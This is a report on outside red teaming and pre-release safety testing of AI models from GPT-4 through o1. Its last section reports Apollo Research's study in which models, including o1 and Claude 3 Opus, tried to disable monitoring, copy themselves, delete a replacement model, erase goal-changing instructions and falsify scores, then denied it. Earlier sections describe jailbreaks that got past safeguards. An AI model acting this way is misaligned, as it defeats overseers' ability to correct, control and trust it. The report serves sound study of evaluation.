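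The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent, running on the released GPT-4, had to phish a student who had agreed to be the target, but it researched a different person with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from being able to survive on their own, which would be considerably harder than the tasks they had failed. These results suggest the original finding was right. But the researchers still had not fine-tuned the models, and they expected that fine-tuning could produce much more competent agents.

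OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it was committed to independent auditing and that the system card contained some initial steps. METR has since rejected the word "audited" for its work on GPT-4. Its 2024 statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, calls that work an informal pilot under a confidentiality agreement. METR had no right to disclose its findings to anyone outside OpenAI, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the release. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

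### A tester removed from the program

Nathan Labenz received a preview of GPT-4 in August 2022 because Waymark, a company he co-founded that makes video adverts with AI, was an OpenAI customer. The model's abilities impressed him so much that he asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and he became a member of the red team. He made the full story public in November 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote about it in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* and discussed it again on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

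Labenz describes a small, poorly run team. It had about 30 members, only half of them active, and most had little skill at prompting language models. One tester reported that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3, which Labenz put down to a badly written prompt. OpenAI gave little guidance and told testers not to run benchmarks. The team may have looked small to Labenz because he left in the autumn, with months of testing still to go.

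Labenz says he worked 80 hours a week for two months without pay. That would be about 700 hours, more than the low estimate for all 50 testers combined. Murgia's range of 10 to 40 hours therefore can't cover every tester, even though Labenz was among the people interviewed for that article.

Labenz saw three or four versions of GPT-4. The first would do anything he asked. When he played an anti-AI extremist, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. OpenAI later gave him a version that it expected would refuse unsafe requests. He got past its safeguards within minutes, and when he reported this, OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the result.

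Labenz nevertheless supported the release, because he thought GPT-4 was not powerful enough to help anyone cause a catastrophe, but he was worried about its successors. He asked OpenAI whether it had set conditions that GPT-4 must meet before launch, and whether it had a plan for controlling stronger models. Staff told him there was a plan but they could not discuss it. He consulted friends in AI safety, who put him in touch with a member of OpenAI's board. The board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it.

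Another tester told OpenAI about these conversations, and the company removed Labenz from the program. The board member then wrote that they had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and that they would handle the matter internally.

Labenz is the source for OpenAI's side of this. Staff told him it was not appropriate to have talked to people about the program. The company's wish for secrecy was understandable, because he had described an unreleased model to people who had heard only rumours of it. But he had warned staff that he felt he had to tell someone more senior, and they had not forbidden it. They later said that he had seen the work at an early moment and that they would do some things differently in future.

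His account is one-sided, and he gave it a year later. He told 80,000 Hours that his memory of the board member's words might be slightly off. However, OpenAI's system card supports his description of the model, showing that GPT-4-early complied with many kinds of harmful requests.

Labenz later became much more positive about OpenAI. The company launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with the weaker GPT-3.5, and he found its safeguards far better than those he had tested. He still objected to one fault, which he had reported as a tester months before GPT-4's launch. The model would carry on a phishing conversation even when the request made the crime obvious. He repeated the test on each new version, and GPT-4 kept complying for months after the launch, until November 2023. That month's version refused his original request but accepted a subtler one.

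### Plug-ins and the release date

Many testers told Murgia that OpenAI had done a rigorous safety assessment. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language in AI models at Carnegie Mellon University, said the company had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. Sap had tried hard to get GPT-4 to recommend conversion therapy, even posing as a religious person, but the model kept refusing.

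They were more worried about what OpenAI might connect to the model. By mid-April 2023 the company had launched plug-ins, which let ChatGPT book and order things through services such as Expedia and Instacart. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, imagined a chatbot that could post someone's private information online or get into their bank account. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia, thought internet access could make the system very powerful. OpenAI replied that it had tested the plug-ins before launch, but did not say whether outsiders had taken part.

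The praise and the warnings are compatible because testers can examine a chatbot's answers thoroughly and still learn little about what the same model would do with access to people's accounts. OpenAI had reason to know this before the launch, because the chemistry demonstration depended on outside tools. OpenAI also recommends in its system card that models be tested together with the systems around them.

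Frase expected the risks to grow as more people used GPT-4, since systems behave differently in real use. She proposed a public register of incidents, similar to those for consumer fraud. Sara Kingsley, a labour-market researcher at Carnegie Mellon, wanted developers to display the risks in a format like a nutrition label.

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans for GPT-4 would affect the race between AI developers, which it feared would lower safety standards. They predicted that waiting another six months and making a quieter announcement would each reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not wait another six. According to Futurism's *How About a Break?*, Aviv Ovadya, another of the testers, complained that there were few incentives to do red teaming at all, "let alone slow down AI releases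 enough" to leave time for it.

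## Crowdworkers, specialists and standing networks, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI picked GPT-4's testers for their expertise and recruited them for that one model. Other campaigns used different kinds of testers. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on an experiment with hundreds of people it had hired online without knowing their expertise. In 2023 it worked with specialists in a single subject. OpenAI then set up a standing pool of testers, and in 2026 Microsoft began funding university labs.

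### Anthropic's crowd

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States through two websites for casual work, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Anthropic asked them to chat with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly" on a topic of their choice.

The assistant gave two answers to each message, and the tester picked the more harmful one. This gave testers twice as many chances to catch a bad answer. Anthropic also used thousands of these choices to train a second model to score how harmless an answer was. At the end of each conversation, testers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

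The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, each a whole conversation. Anthropic randomly assigned them to models of three sizes, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), without telling them which one they had. Each size came in four versions.

| Version | How it works | How well it resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Sees one sample conversation, so that it replies like a chatbot | The baseline, with no trend by size |
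| Prompted | Sees 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | Little different from the plain version |
| Rejection sampling | Writes 16 answers, of which the scoring model discards all but the two least harmful | Best overall, with no trend by size |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Learns to write answers that the scoring model marks highly | Better with size on the scoring model's marks, and level with rejection sampling at the largest size |

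Rejection sampling came out best, but Ganguli and colleagues thought this was partly because it gave evasive answers, which are safe but not very useful.

The result for reinforcement learning is weaker than it looks because the improvement with size appears only in the scoring model's ratings, and Anthropic had trained these versions to get high ratings from that model. The testers' own ratings showed no clear trend.

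Anthropic's earlier work, which used a fixed list of test prompts, had suggested that the sample conversations used in the prompted version made a model much less toxic. They made no discernible difference against human testers. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less hostile than a live opponent, who can try something else when the first attempt fails. This is a good argument for using human testers, even untrained ones.

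### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

The testers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. To check whether others agreed, Anthropic had three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks, 500 on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest model trained with reinforcement learning.

The reviewers often disagreed. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The tester and the three reviewers together scored 0.32 on the five-point scale. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised this to 0.49, and leaving out the original tester raised it to 0.55. Anthropic had deliberately not defined "harmful", so some disagreement was to be expected. The 35% figure therefore means little by itself. The comparisons between models are more reliable, because testers were assigned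 to models at random and the same loose standard applied to every model.

About 50 people made some 80% of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues checked and found that these testers had not distorted the main results. But Mechanical Turk workers were paid for each set of conversations they finished, and some saved time by repeatedly sending the same request with a word or two changed, so the total of 38,961 attacks overstates how many different ideas the crowd had.

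### What the crowd missed

The crowdworkers were good at finding harms that any adult can recognise. In the reviewed sample, the most common attacks involved discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. Attacks in that last category succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. In the full set, Ganguli and colleagues also found 916 attempts to extract personal information, and some of the addresses the assistant gave in reply were made up.

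Anthropic had partly trained the models on computer code, but no tester asked for a harmful program. Some testers asked about bombs or illegal drugs, but Anthropic did not know whether those testers could judge if the answers were correct. Anthropic's own staff, trying the models informally, found a class of successful attacks that does not appear in the crowdworkers' data.

The experiment was research not tied to a particular launch, so there was no release to delay or change, but it did affect training. Testers aimed 17,739 of the attacks, nearly half, at the largest prompted model because Anthropic needed that many to train the scoring model. Anthropic also published the attacks for other researchers, although it recognised that someone could use them to train a more harmful model.

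### 150 hours on biology

Ganguli and colleagues suggested that outside organisations with specialist knowledge could test the subjects that crowdworkers couldn't judge. Anthropic tried something similar in 2023 on the subject of biological weapons. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. If GPT-4's testers divided their time evenly among thirteen fields, probably no field received more time than that. Anthropic did not publish the number of experts or explain whether it counted each person's time or the length of the sessions.

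Unlike open-ended red teaming, the project required a plan. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the experts and Anthropic's staff first worked out which routes to a biological attack AI might make easier, and which obstacles currently stop people. They then chose tasks to test whether the model could help someone past those obstacles. A single alarming answer would be weak evidence that it could, because an attacker would need many pieces of accurate information that fit together.

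The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools used on the public product. Anthropic also taught them how to get past the model's refusals, so the version they tested evidently still refused some requests. The training was probably useful, since Nathan Labenz had complained that most of GPT-4's testers had little skill at prompting.

The experts found that the model could sometimes produce detailed, accurate and useful expert-level knowledge, though this was rare in most of the areas they studied. Larger models were more capable, and Anthropic expected access to outside tools to add to the danger. It concluded that a model without safeguards could let an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and do some things that would be impossible without the model. Both effects were probably small in 2023, but Anthropic warned that they could become real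 risks within two to three years.

The comparison with the internet seems to rest largely on the experts' judgement. Anthropic's list of experiments it still wanted to run included measuring how much faster people work with a model than with a search engine.

### The tests and filters that followed

Anthropic turned the experts' knowledge into quantitative tests that it could run on later models. The tests are sensitive because a good set of questions about building a weapon reveals part of how to build one.

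Anthropic also made two kinds of change to its models. Changes in training helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, and reduced harmful answers "meaningfully". Classifiers then filtered the remaining harmful answers, to make it harder for anyone to collect the long chain of expert information an attack would require. Anthropic wrote in July 2023 that these measures were in place on its public model. It gave no before-and-after figures, and did not say whether it had added the measures before or after the model's launch.

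Specialists can judge answers that a crowd can't, but outsiders can't check much of the result. Anyone can download the crowd's attacks and dispute Anthropic's reading of them, but Anthropic called the details of the biology work "highly sensitive" and shared them with governments and other AI companies instead of publishing them. Specialist testing is also narrow by design, and six months with biosecurity experts would not have revealed the prejudice in Farsi that Roya Pakzad found in GPT-4.

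### OpenAI's standing network

OpenAI opened its Red Teaming Network in September 2023. It wanted a pool of people it could call on at any stage of a model's development, instead of starting a new search before each major launch. In its call for members, OpenAI (2023) listed 26 fields of interest, twice as many as for GPT-4, including chemistry, law, child safety and steganography (hiding secret messages). Applicants needed expertise in a relevant field, a commitment to AI safety and no conflicts of interest, but they did not need technical skills or experience with AI. OpenAI also looked for people from under-represented groups and different parts of the world, and for speakers of more than one language. Applications closed on 1 December 2023.

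Members could commit as little as five to ten hours a year, whereas GPT-4's testers had mostly spent 10 to 40 hours on that one model. OpenAI chose members for each project according to fit, so joining did not guarantee the chance to test a particular system. It said it would favour new perspectives in later campaigns, and it might also ask members about a product already on the market. OpenAI paid members for the projects they joined, under confidentiality agreements.

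Some members tested one system after another. *OpenAI*, a case study by the security firm ControlPlane, describes how the firm's employee Torin van den Bulk tested GPT-4o and later Operator (which uses websites on a person's behalf), the reasoning model o3-mini, and the research assistant Deep Research. A tester with that experience can recognize earlier faults when they return.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers see models before release, which may give them an unfair advantage in research or business. ControlPlane sells AI security services and uses its work for OpenAI to advertise them. It therefore has some reason to want OpenAI to invite it back, though this doesn't make its findings wrong.

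### GPT-4o's testers

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in stages from May 2024, was the first major test of this broader recruitment. The GPT-4o system card lists the testers' areas of expertise, which are the same 26 fields, in the same order, as in the call for members. Many of the testers probably came through the network, though OpenAI did not publish how many.

OpenAI has also put the size of the group at more than 70 outside experts in a safety update and more than 100 in the system card. The lower number is probably an earlier count. The four phases had 170 places in total, so some people must have taken part in more than one phase unless the group was much larger than 100.

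Later phases added testers and gave them more ways to use the model. The first ten testers were limited to one exchange per conversation, in sound or text. Later groups could hold longer conversations and show the model images, and the last could also show it video. OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and attack the safeguards as the company built them.

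### The wrong voice

The best-known discovery was that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI addressed this with further training and a classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking and ends the conversation if the voice is not the approved one. OpenAI reports that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in its internal tests, which included clips where the model had copied a voice from the prompt. About 4% of the classifier's alarms in English were false, and about 5% in other languages. OpenAI warned that the classifier might cut off conversations in other languages more often than necessary.

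The fix is therefore mostly outside the model, in a classifier. OpenAI wrote that unintentional imitation "still exists as a weakness", but that the classifier keeps the remaining risk small. The fault would return if a developer used the model without the classifier.

OpenAI says the testers' data prompted several of the measurements in the system card, but does not specify which. The early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a person by their voice 83% of the time, and the released version did so 98% of the time. When users asked it to infer things about a speaker, such as their intelligence or accent, the share of appropriate responses rose from 60% to 84%. These figures compare two versions of the same model, unlike the headline figure for GPT-4. Ahmad and colleagues add that the range of voices and accents among the testers helped OpenAI create tests of whether the model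 worked equally well for different speakers.

Several problems were unresolved when OpenAI published the card in August 2024. Background noise, echoes and interruptions could weaken the model's safeguards. Testers got it to repeat false claims and conspiracy theories aloud, and worried that an emotional delivery would make the falsehoods more convincing. The model sometimes spoke languages other than English with a non-native accent.

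During early testing, including red teaming, OpenAI also noticed people talking to the model as if they had a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." A few hours of testing can't show how such attachment develops over a year, and OpenAI called for longer studies with more varied users.

### A squeezed week before the launch

Outside testing was still under way when OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May with text output only. The voice feature came later, so its testers had time to influence it. If they found problems with text after the launch, OpenAI could only correct them in the released model.

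OpenAI's internal testing was more hurried. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed a set of safety tests into one week. The tests were part of the Preparedness Framework, its new procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Three people familiar with the matter said that safety team members had felt pressure to rush to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

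OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She cited extensive internal and external tests and the features OpenAI had held back, and said it would allow more time in future. An anonymous member of the preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it."

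The same person said that in April the team had agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already examined. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. But it had to warn the advisory group that reviews such results to expect little time for the review.

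The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ over whether a week was enough. The results give some support to OpenAI. Its advisers rated the model a borderline medium risk for persuasion and low for everything else, which allowed a release under the framework. After the text launch, METR tested GPT-4o on 86 tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4 in its ability to act on its own. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could scheme against its overseers with catastrophic results.

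Still, a modest model passing a rushed test is little evidence that the test would have caught a dangerous one. The party was already planned, so reviewers short of time would have found it hard to argue for a delay. More outside testers would not have helped, since the constraint was the launch date.

### Microsoft's alliance

Microsoft relied mainly on its own employees to test Bing Chat. In July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, where it conceded that no internal team could match the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills that testing now requires. Through the alliance, Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its red team for particular tests.

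The University of Washington and New York University are among the members. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that Tseng's lab at Washington, which studies how technology harms people in their relationships and daily lives, received $25,000. NYU (2026) announced a gift of the same size to its Alignment Research Group, which works on the longer-term dangers of highly capable AI. If all 18 labs received that much, Microsoft gave $450,000 in total.

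The gifts come without conditions, and Microsoft says it does not want to steer the research towards its products. Some labs are studying how attackers could manipulate AI systems, while others are studying how AI could help defenders. The labs have more freedom than the members of OpenAI's network, who test what OpenAI asks them to test. However, at least one lab already had a tie to Microsoft, as Tseng had recently finished a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to its work on AI safety.

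Microsoft's announcement contains no test results and doesn't name any model that the alliance has examined. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) presents EXTRA as a way to expand research on important risks, and reports that the company's in-house red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Independent labs with their own questions may well find problems Microsoft would not have thought to look for, especially in languages its staff don't speak. But they are also free to spend the money on research that has no bearing on the next launch. Microsoft has not said whether any of the labs will get access to a model before its public release.

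## The first government tests: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the testers for their early models and usually paid them. In late 2024 two government institutes, one American and one British, tested a new model from each company before release and published the results.

### The promise at Bletchley Park

In June 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

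In November 2023, Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI took part in a session on testing. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which was meant to be ready to test the models due in 2024.

In the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes of the session into practice. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outside evaluations take place, but no company committed to hand over a particular model or to wait for the results before launching one. TIME later described a much stronger outcome, in which nine AI companies agreed to share their models with government institutes before deployment.

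In April 2024 Politico reported that AI companies had not provided most of the access. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the story, only Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had just released Claude 3 without giving the institute access first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

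Clark's point was reasonable, because the Bletchley statement didn't specify how long a test should take or which version of a model the testers should get. But Google DeepMind had evidently found a way to arrange such tests. UK AISI announced its first published results in its *Fourth progress report*. They came from tests in April 2024 of models that were already public.

### What the August 2024 agreements required

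In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each memorandum as a framework for giving the institute access to major new models before and after their release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With US Government on Safe AI Testing* adds that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

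*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda are not legally binding. The institute could test what the companies gave it and offer advice, but it could not compel them to hand over a model or delay a launch. The agreements still achieved more than the Bletchley statement had, because the first test took place within two months.

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

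Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. In their joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) write that they had "a limited period of access" before then, but do not give the number of days. Each institute ran its own tests, and both shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release. They compared the new model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. All three were already publicly available, so the comparison indicated whether the new model added to the existing danger.

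In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, running commands in a loop until it finished the task or ran out of steps, as GPT-4 had in ARC's tests. Staff practised on separate tasks first so they could fix faults in the set-up that might limit the model's performance.

Only the US institute published results on biology. It used 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical research from LAB-Bench, a public test that includes scores from human experts with PhD-level training. The model did significantly worse than the experts on cloning DNA, laboratory protocols and reading figures, and about as well as they did on reading tables. On DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts when it had software for analysing them, and worse without it. The questions did not test knowledge of biological weapons. The institute also cautioned that high scores on multiple-choice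 questions would not show whether a model helps people succeed in a laboratory.

To test hacking skills, both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. They counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. UK AISI had 47 challenges, 32 of them developed privately so that the answers were less likely to be in the model's training data. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the challenges that a technically skilled non-expert could solve, compared with 82% for the best comparison model. On challenges for an "apprentice", someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, it solved 36%, and the best comparison model solved 29%. On the US institute's 40 public challenges, it solved 32.5%, and the best comparison model solved 35%.

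The last two gaps each amount to one challenge. The model solved five of the 14 apprentice challenges, while its best rival solved four. It solved 13 of the 40 public challenges, one fewer than its best rival. UK testers also gave the model hints on some challenges it had failed. On one of the hardest, it consistently found two of the three security flaws but could not complete the central step even with help.

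The institutes also tested software and AI development. The US institute asked the upgraded Sonnet to improve other machine learning models, and scored the results from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best human result. Sonnet averaged 57%, and the best comparison model averaged 48%. On UK AISI's software engineering tasks, Sonnet scored 66% and the best comparison model 64%. On its general reasoning tasks, the scores were 47% and 35%. UK AISI adapted just over half of its task types from METR, a private evaluator.

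### Safeguards that failed most of the time

UK AISI tested the safeguards with an attack it had prepared for the previous Sonnet and had not adapted to the new one. On one set of harmful requests, the upgraded model complied 78% of the time on a single attempt, and it complied with 98% of the requests at least once in five attempts. On a private set about criminal activity, the figures were 72% and 85%. When the model worked as an agent, another attack raised its compliance from 13% to 84%.

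An attack can also make a model's answers worse, which would make its compliance with harmful requests less dangerous. UK AISI checked for this with harmless science questions, and the model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

The US institute used a helpful-only version of the upgraded Sonnet to grade each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Anthropic had not made this version public, so the institute had more access than customers had. Without an attack, 98% of answers received the lowest grade. Under each of four attacks, at least half received a 4 or a 5. The grader was only roughly reliable. It matched the staff's grade on 32 of 50 sample answers, though it was more than one point off on only three.

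It is hard to tell whether the upgrade made the model safer or less safe in this respect. The first attack worked 99% of the time on the old Sonnet, but UK AISI had designed it for that model. A different attack worked 36% of the time on the new model and 25% on the old one. US AISI and UK AISI note that other developers' models are vulnerable too. They tested only the safeguards built into the system, not other measures a company can take against misuse.

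The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the results revealed "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards. The criticism is fair on safeguards but overstated on biology, because the model beat the experts on only one set of multiple-choice questions.

### An unfinished version of o1

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. The institutes again had access for only a limited time, and this time they did not test safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that they had an early version of o1 without all the protections planned for the public release. This version also had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the institutes adjusted their software to help it recover from errors.

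The institutes compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. Comparing the Sonnet's scores in the two reports helps show how reliable the results are.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet, November report | Upgraded Sonnet, December report | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% |
| UK, non-expert hacking challenges | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| UK, apprentice hacking challenges | 36% | 46% | 36% |
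| US, improving machine learning models | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| UK, software engineering | 66% | 67% | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores differed by up to ten percentage points between reports, although the model was the same. The institutes had changed some details, such as the number of attempts at the machine learning tasks, and the sets of tasks were small. A ten-point difference between two models in one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable. The December report gives o1's apprentice score as 46% in its summary but 36% in the detailed results. The lower figure is probably right, since NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also uses it.

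The result on the US hacking challenges is more convincing. The model solved every challenge that any of the others had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts. It also kept solving more challenges as it took more steps, while the other models mostly levelled off, so allowing it more steps might have raised its score further.

In biology, o1 performed about as well as the comparison models. The US institute also rewrote some of the multiple-choice questions on DNA and protein sequences so that the models had to supply their own answers. Scores generally fell, which suggests the models had earlier got some questions right by eliminating wrong options. But many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as a length of 380 when the correct one was 379.

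The faults in the early version probably hid some of o1's ability. On one type of UK AISI task, which requires a model to work with unreliable tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and its predecessor, o1-preview, 73%. It seems unlikely that o1 was that much less capable. UK AISI wrote that it could not say how capable o1 was at its best, given the time constraints and other limitations.

### Whether the tests changed either release

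Before the releases, the institutes told both companies what they had found, but their reports do not name anything that either company changed in response. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledges the joint test and a separate assessment by METR. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentions the institutes' evaluations but leaves out the results. The public version of o1 had more protections than the version the institutes tested, but OpenAI had planned to add them anyway.

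The published record therefore doesn't show whether the tests had any effect on either model. Anthropic could have adjusted the safeguards after hearing the findings without outsiders being able to tell. There is better evidence that the DALL-E 2 campaign had an effect, because OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against sexual images before launch.

The capability results also gave little reason for a delay. According to NIST, o1 performed largely on a par with models already in use, except on the cryptography challenges. Sonnet's safeguard results were worse, but the previous version was already public and had similar weaknesses, so holding back the upgrade would have prevented little harm.

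Both institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and expected users with more time to get better performance out of the models. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the results may understate what the models could do. NIST published the Sonnet results four weeks after the model's release and the o1 results 13 days after.

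### Government testers and private ones

Government institutes can get help from experts whom private evaluators cannot easily recruit. For the o1 test, the US institute had help from cyber experts at the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and biology experts at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. In Britain, the Home Office, which oversees policing, helped UK AISI with its requests about crime. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* argues that such institutes are valuable because they have national security information that AI companies lack. It also quotes Clark, who now calls third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem."

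The institutes are publicly funded, so they don't lose a fee if they report a harsh finding. They could still lose access to the next model, because the company decides whether to provide it. METR, which is also independent of the companies, faces the same risk.

Government testers also answer to politicians. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the US institute renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Testers' access to secret information also makes their results harder to check. UK AISI published no biology findings on Sonnet or o1, so outsiders do not know whether it found anything serious.

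### More agreements, still voluntary

The US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so this brought the total to five developers. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that the developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

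UK AISI has kept its access too. Both institutes worked on ChatGPT agent in 2025. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that got to test it. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute released its findings six days after the announcement. Sunak, who created the institute, told the paper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions should do it, but the institute still needed Anthropic's permission to test Mythos.

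Hersey (2025) wrote in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that, as of September 2025, no rules required developers to share models for evaluation. The United States has since added more voluntary arrangements. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that led to a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The White House finished the framework by early August, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that companies may decline to take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not judge what a participating company had agreed to.

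Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation, with independent audits and stronger internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Unlike the institutes, these auditors will work for the companies whose models they examine.

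## Outside tests for deception and autonomy, 2024 to 2025

The American and British institutes mostly tested o1's knowledge and hacking ability. Private evaluators tested o1 and later models for other dangers. Apollo Research examined whether a model would deceive the people in charge of it, and METR measured how much a model could do on its own. Their published results on OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 include the clearest known case of an outside tester advising a company not to release the version it had tested.

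### A goal and a reason to hide it

Apollo published its study on 5 December 2024, the day OpenAI released o1. It tested whether models can "scheme", meaning hide their true abilities and aims from people while pursuing a goal. *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways*, a news summary of the study, reports that Alexander Meinke, Bronson Schoen and Jérémy Scheurer led the work. They tested o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

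The model played an agent that could run commands and change files on a computer. Apollo gave it a goal and a task, and placed messages among the files it would read showing that the people it worked for had a different goal or planned to replace it. TIME's *New tests reveal AI capacity for deception* describes a run in which Claude 3 Opus had the goal of spreading renewable energy. It read that its fictional employer cared about profits from its existing energy business and was about to shut the model down. The model took steps to copy itself to another server, and when people asked about this, it replied that it had no such ability. It could not actually have copied itself, because Apollo had no access to the model's own files.

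Apollo often added a strong nudge, telling the model to make sure it achieved its goal in the long term and saying that "nothing else matters." It ran the tests hundreds of times per model, with and without the nudge. *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways* gives these rates for o1.

| What o1 did | With the nudge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to switch off its monitoring | 2% | 0.3% |
| Tried to delete the model due to replace it | 13% | Never |
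| Deleted new instructions that would have changed its goal | At least 1% | Never |
| Invented scores instead of calculating them | 22% | 5% |
| Calculated the scores, then changed them | 7% | Never |
| Altered the emails it was scoring | 16% | Never |

The last three rows come from the same test. In one version, o1 had the goal of buying only from ethical suppliers, and a user asked it to rank some purchases by cost. Of the six models, only o1 manipulated the data and then denied it.

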